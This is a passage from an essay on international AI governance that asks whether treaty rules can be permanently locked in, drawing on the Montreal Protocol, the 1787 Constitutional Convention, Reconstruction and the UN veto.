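Expiry dates therefore suit privileges, such as a special vote for the leading AI powers, better than they suit safety limits. A safety limit could stay in force while members adjusted its details by majority vote. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the change binds every member without new ratifications. The EU's AI Act similarly lets the European Commission change the amount of computation above which a model faces stricter duties.

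### Can later shocks undo lock-in?

The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman calls a period when a mobilized public renegotiates its basic political rules, sometimes outside the official procedure, a "constitutional moment". It is a critical juncture in which the rules for making rules can also change. Advanced AI could cause one if it quickly transformed work, war and government, and especially if it made rulers less dependent on the people they govern.

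Such moments can undo rules that look impossible to change. In 1787, amending the Articles of Confederation, then the American constitution, required every state's consent. Congress had asked the delegates only to revise the Articles, but they decided to "scrap them entirely", in the words of the National Archives' *Voting Record of the Constitutional Convention, 1787*. Their new Constitution would take effect once nine states had ratified it, but only among the states that had done so. Like the governments that banned landmines, the delegates avoided a veto by working outside the arrangement that allowed it.

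A shock seems to make an established rule easier to change mainly when it removes or weakens the rule's defenders. The Civil War made it possible to change the Constitution by weakening the people who had defended slavery. Louisiana, North Carolina and South Carolina rejected the Fourteenth Amendment, which made former slaves citizens, in 1866 and 1867. All three ratified it in July 1868, after Congress had made ratification a condition for getting their seats back. By contrast, the UN veto survived decolonisation and the end of the Cold War because the states that held it could still block any change to it. Russia inherited the Soviet Union's seat and, with it, the veto.

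The historical record therefore suggests that rules can stay rigid for long periods, but not that they can be locked in permanently. Plant similarly finds no convincing historical example in MacAskill's book of a change that was significant, lasted and would not have happened anyway. MacAskill could answer that old arrangements ended because of wars, revolts and the deaths of rulers, and that AI might prevent all of these. We cannot test that answer against history, so the case for permanent lock-in rests almost entirely on predictions about AI.

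A bad rule can do great harm without being permanent. If AI continues to change every few months, a flawed treaty that lasted ten years could cover the whole period in which governments were still able to steer the technology. Relying on a later shock to correct the mistake could also be very destructive. The US Constitution protected slavery for more than seventy years, and the war that made it possible to amend those protections killed over 600,000 soldiers.
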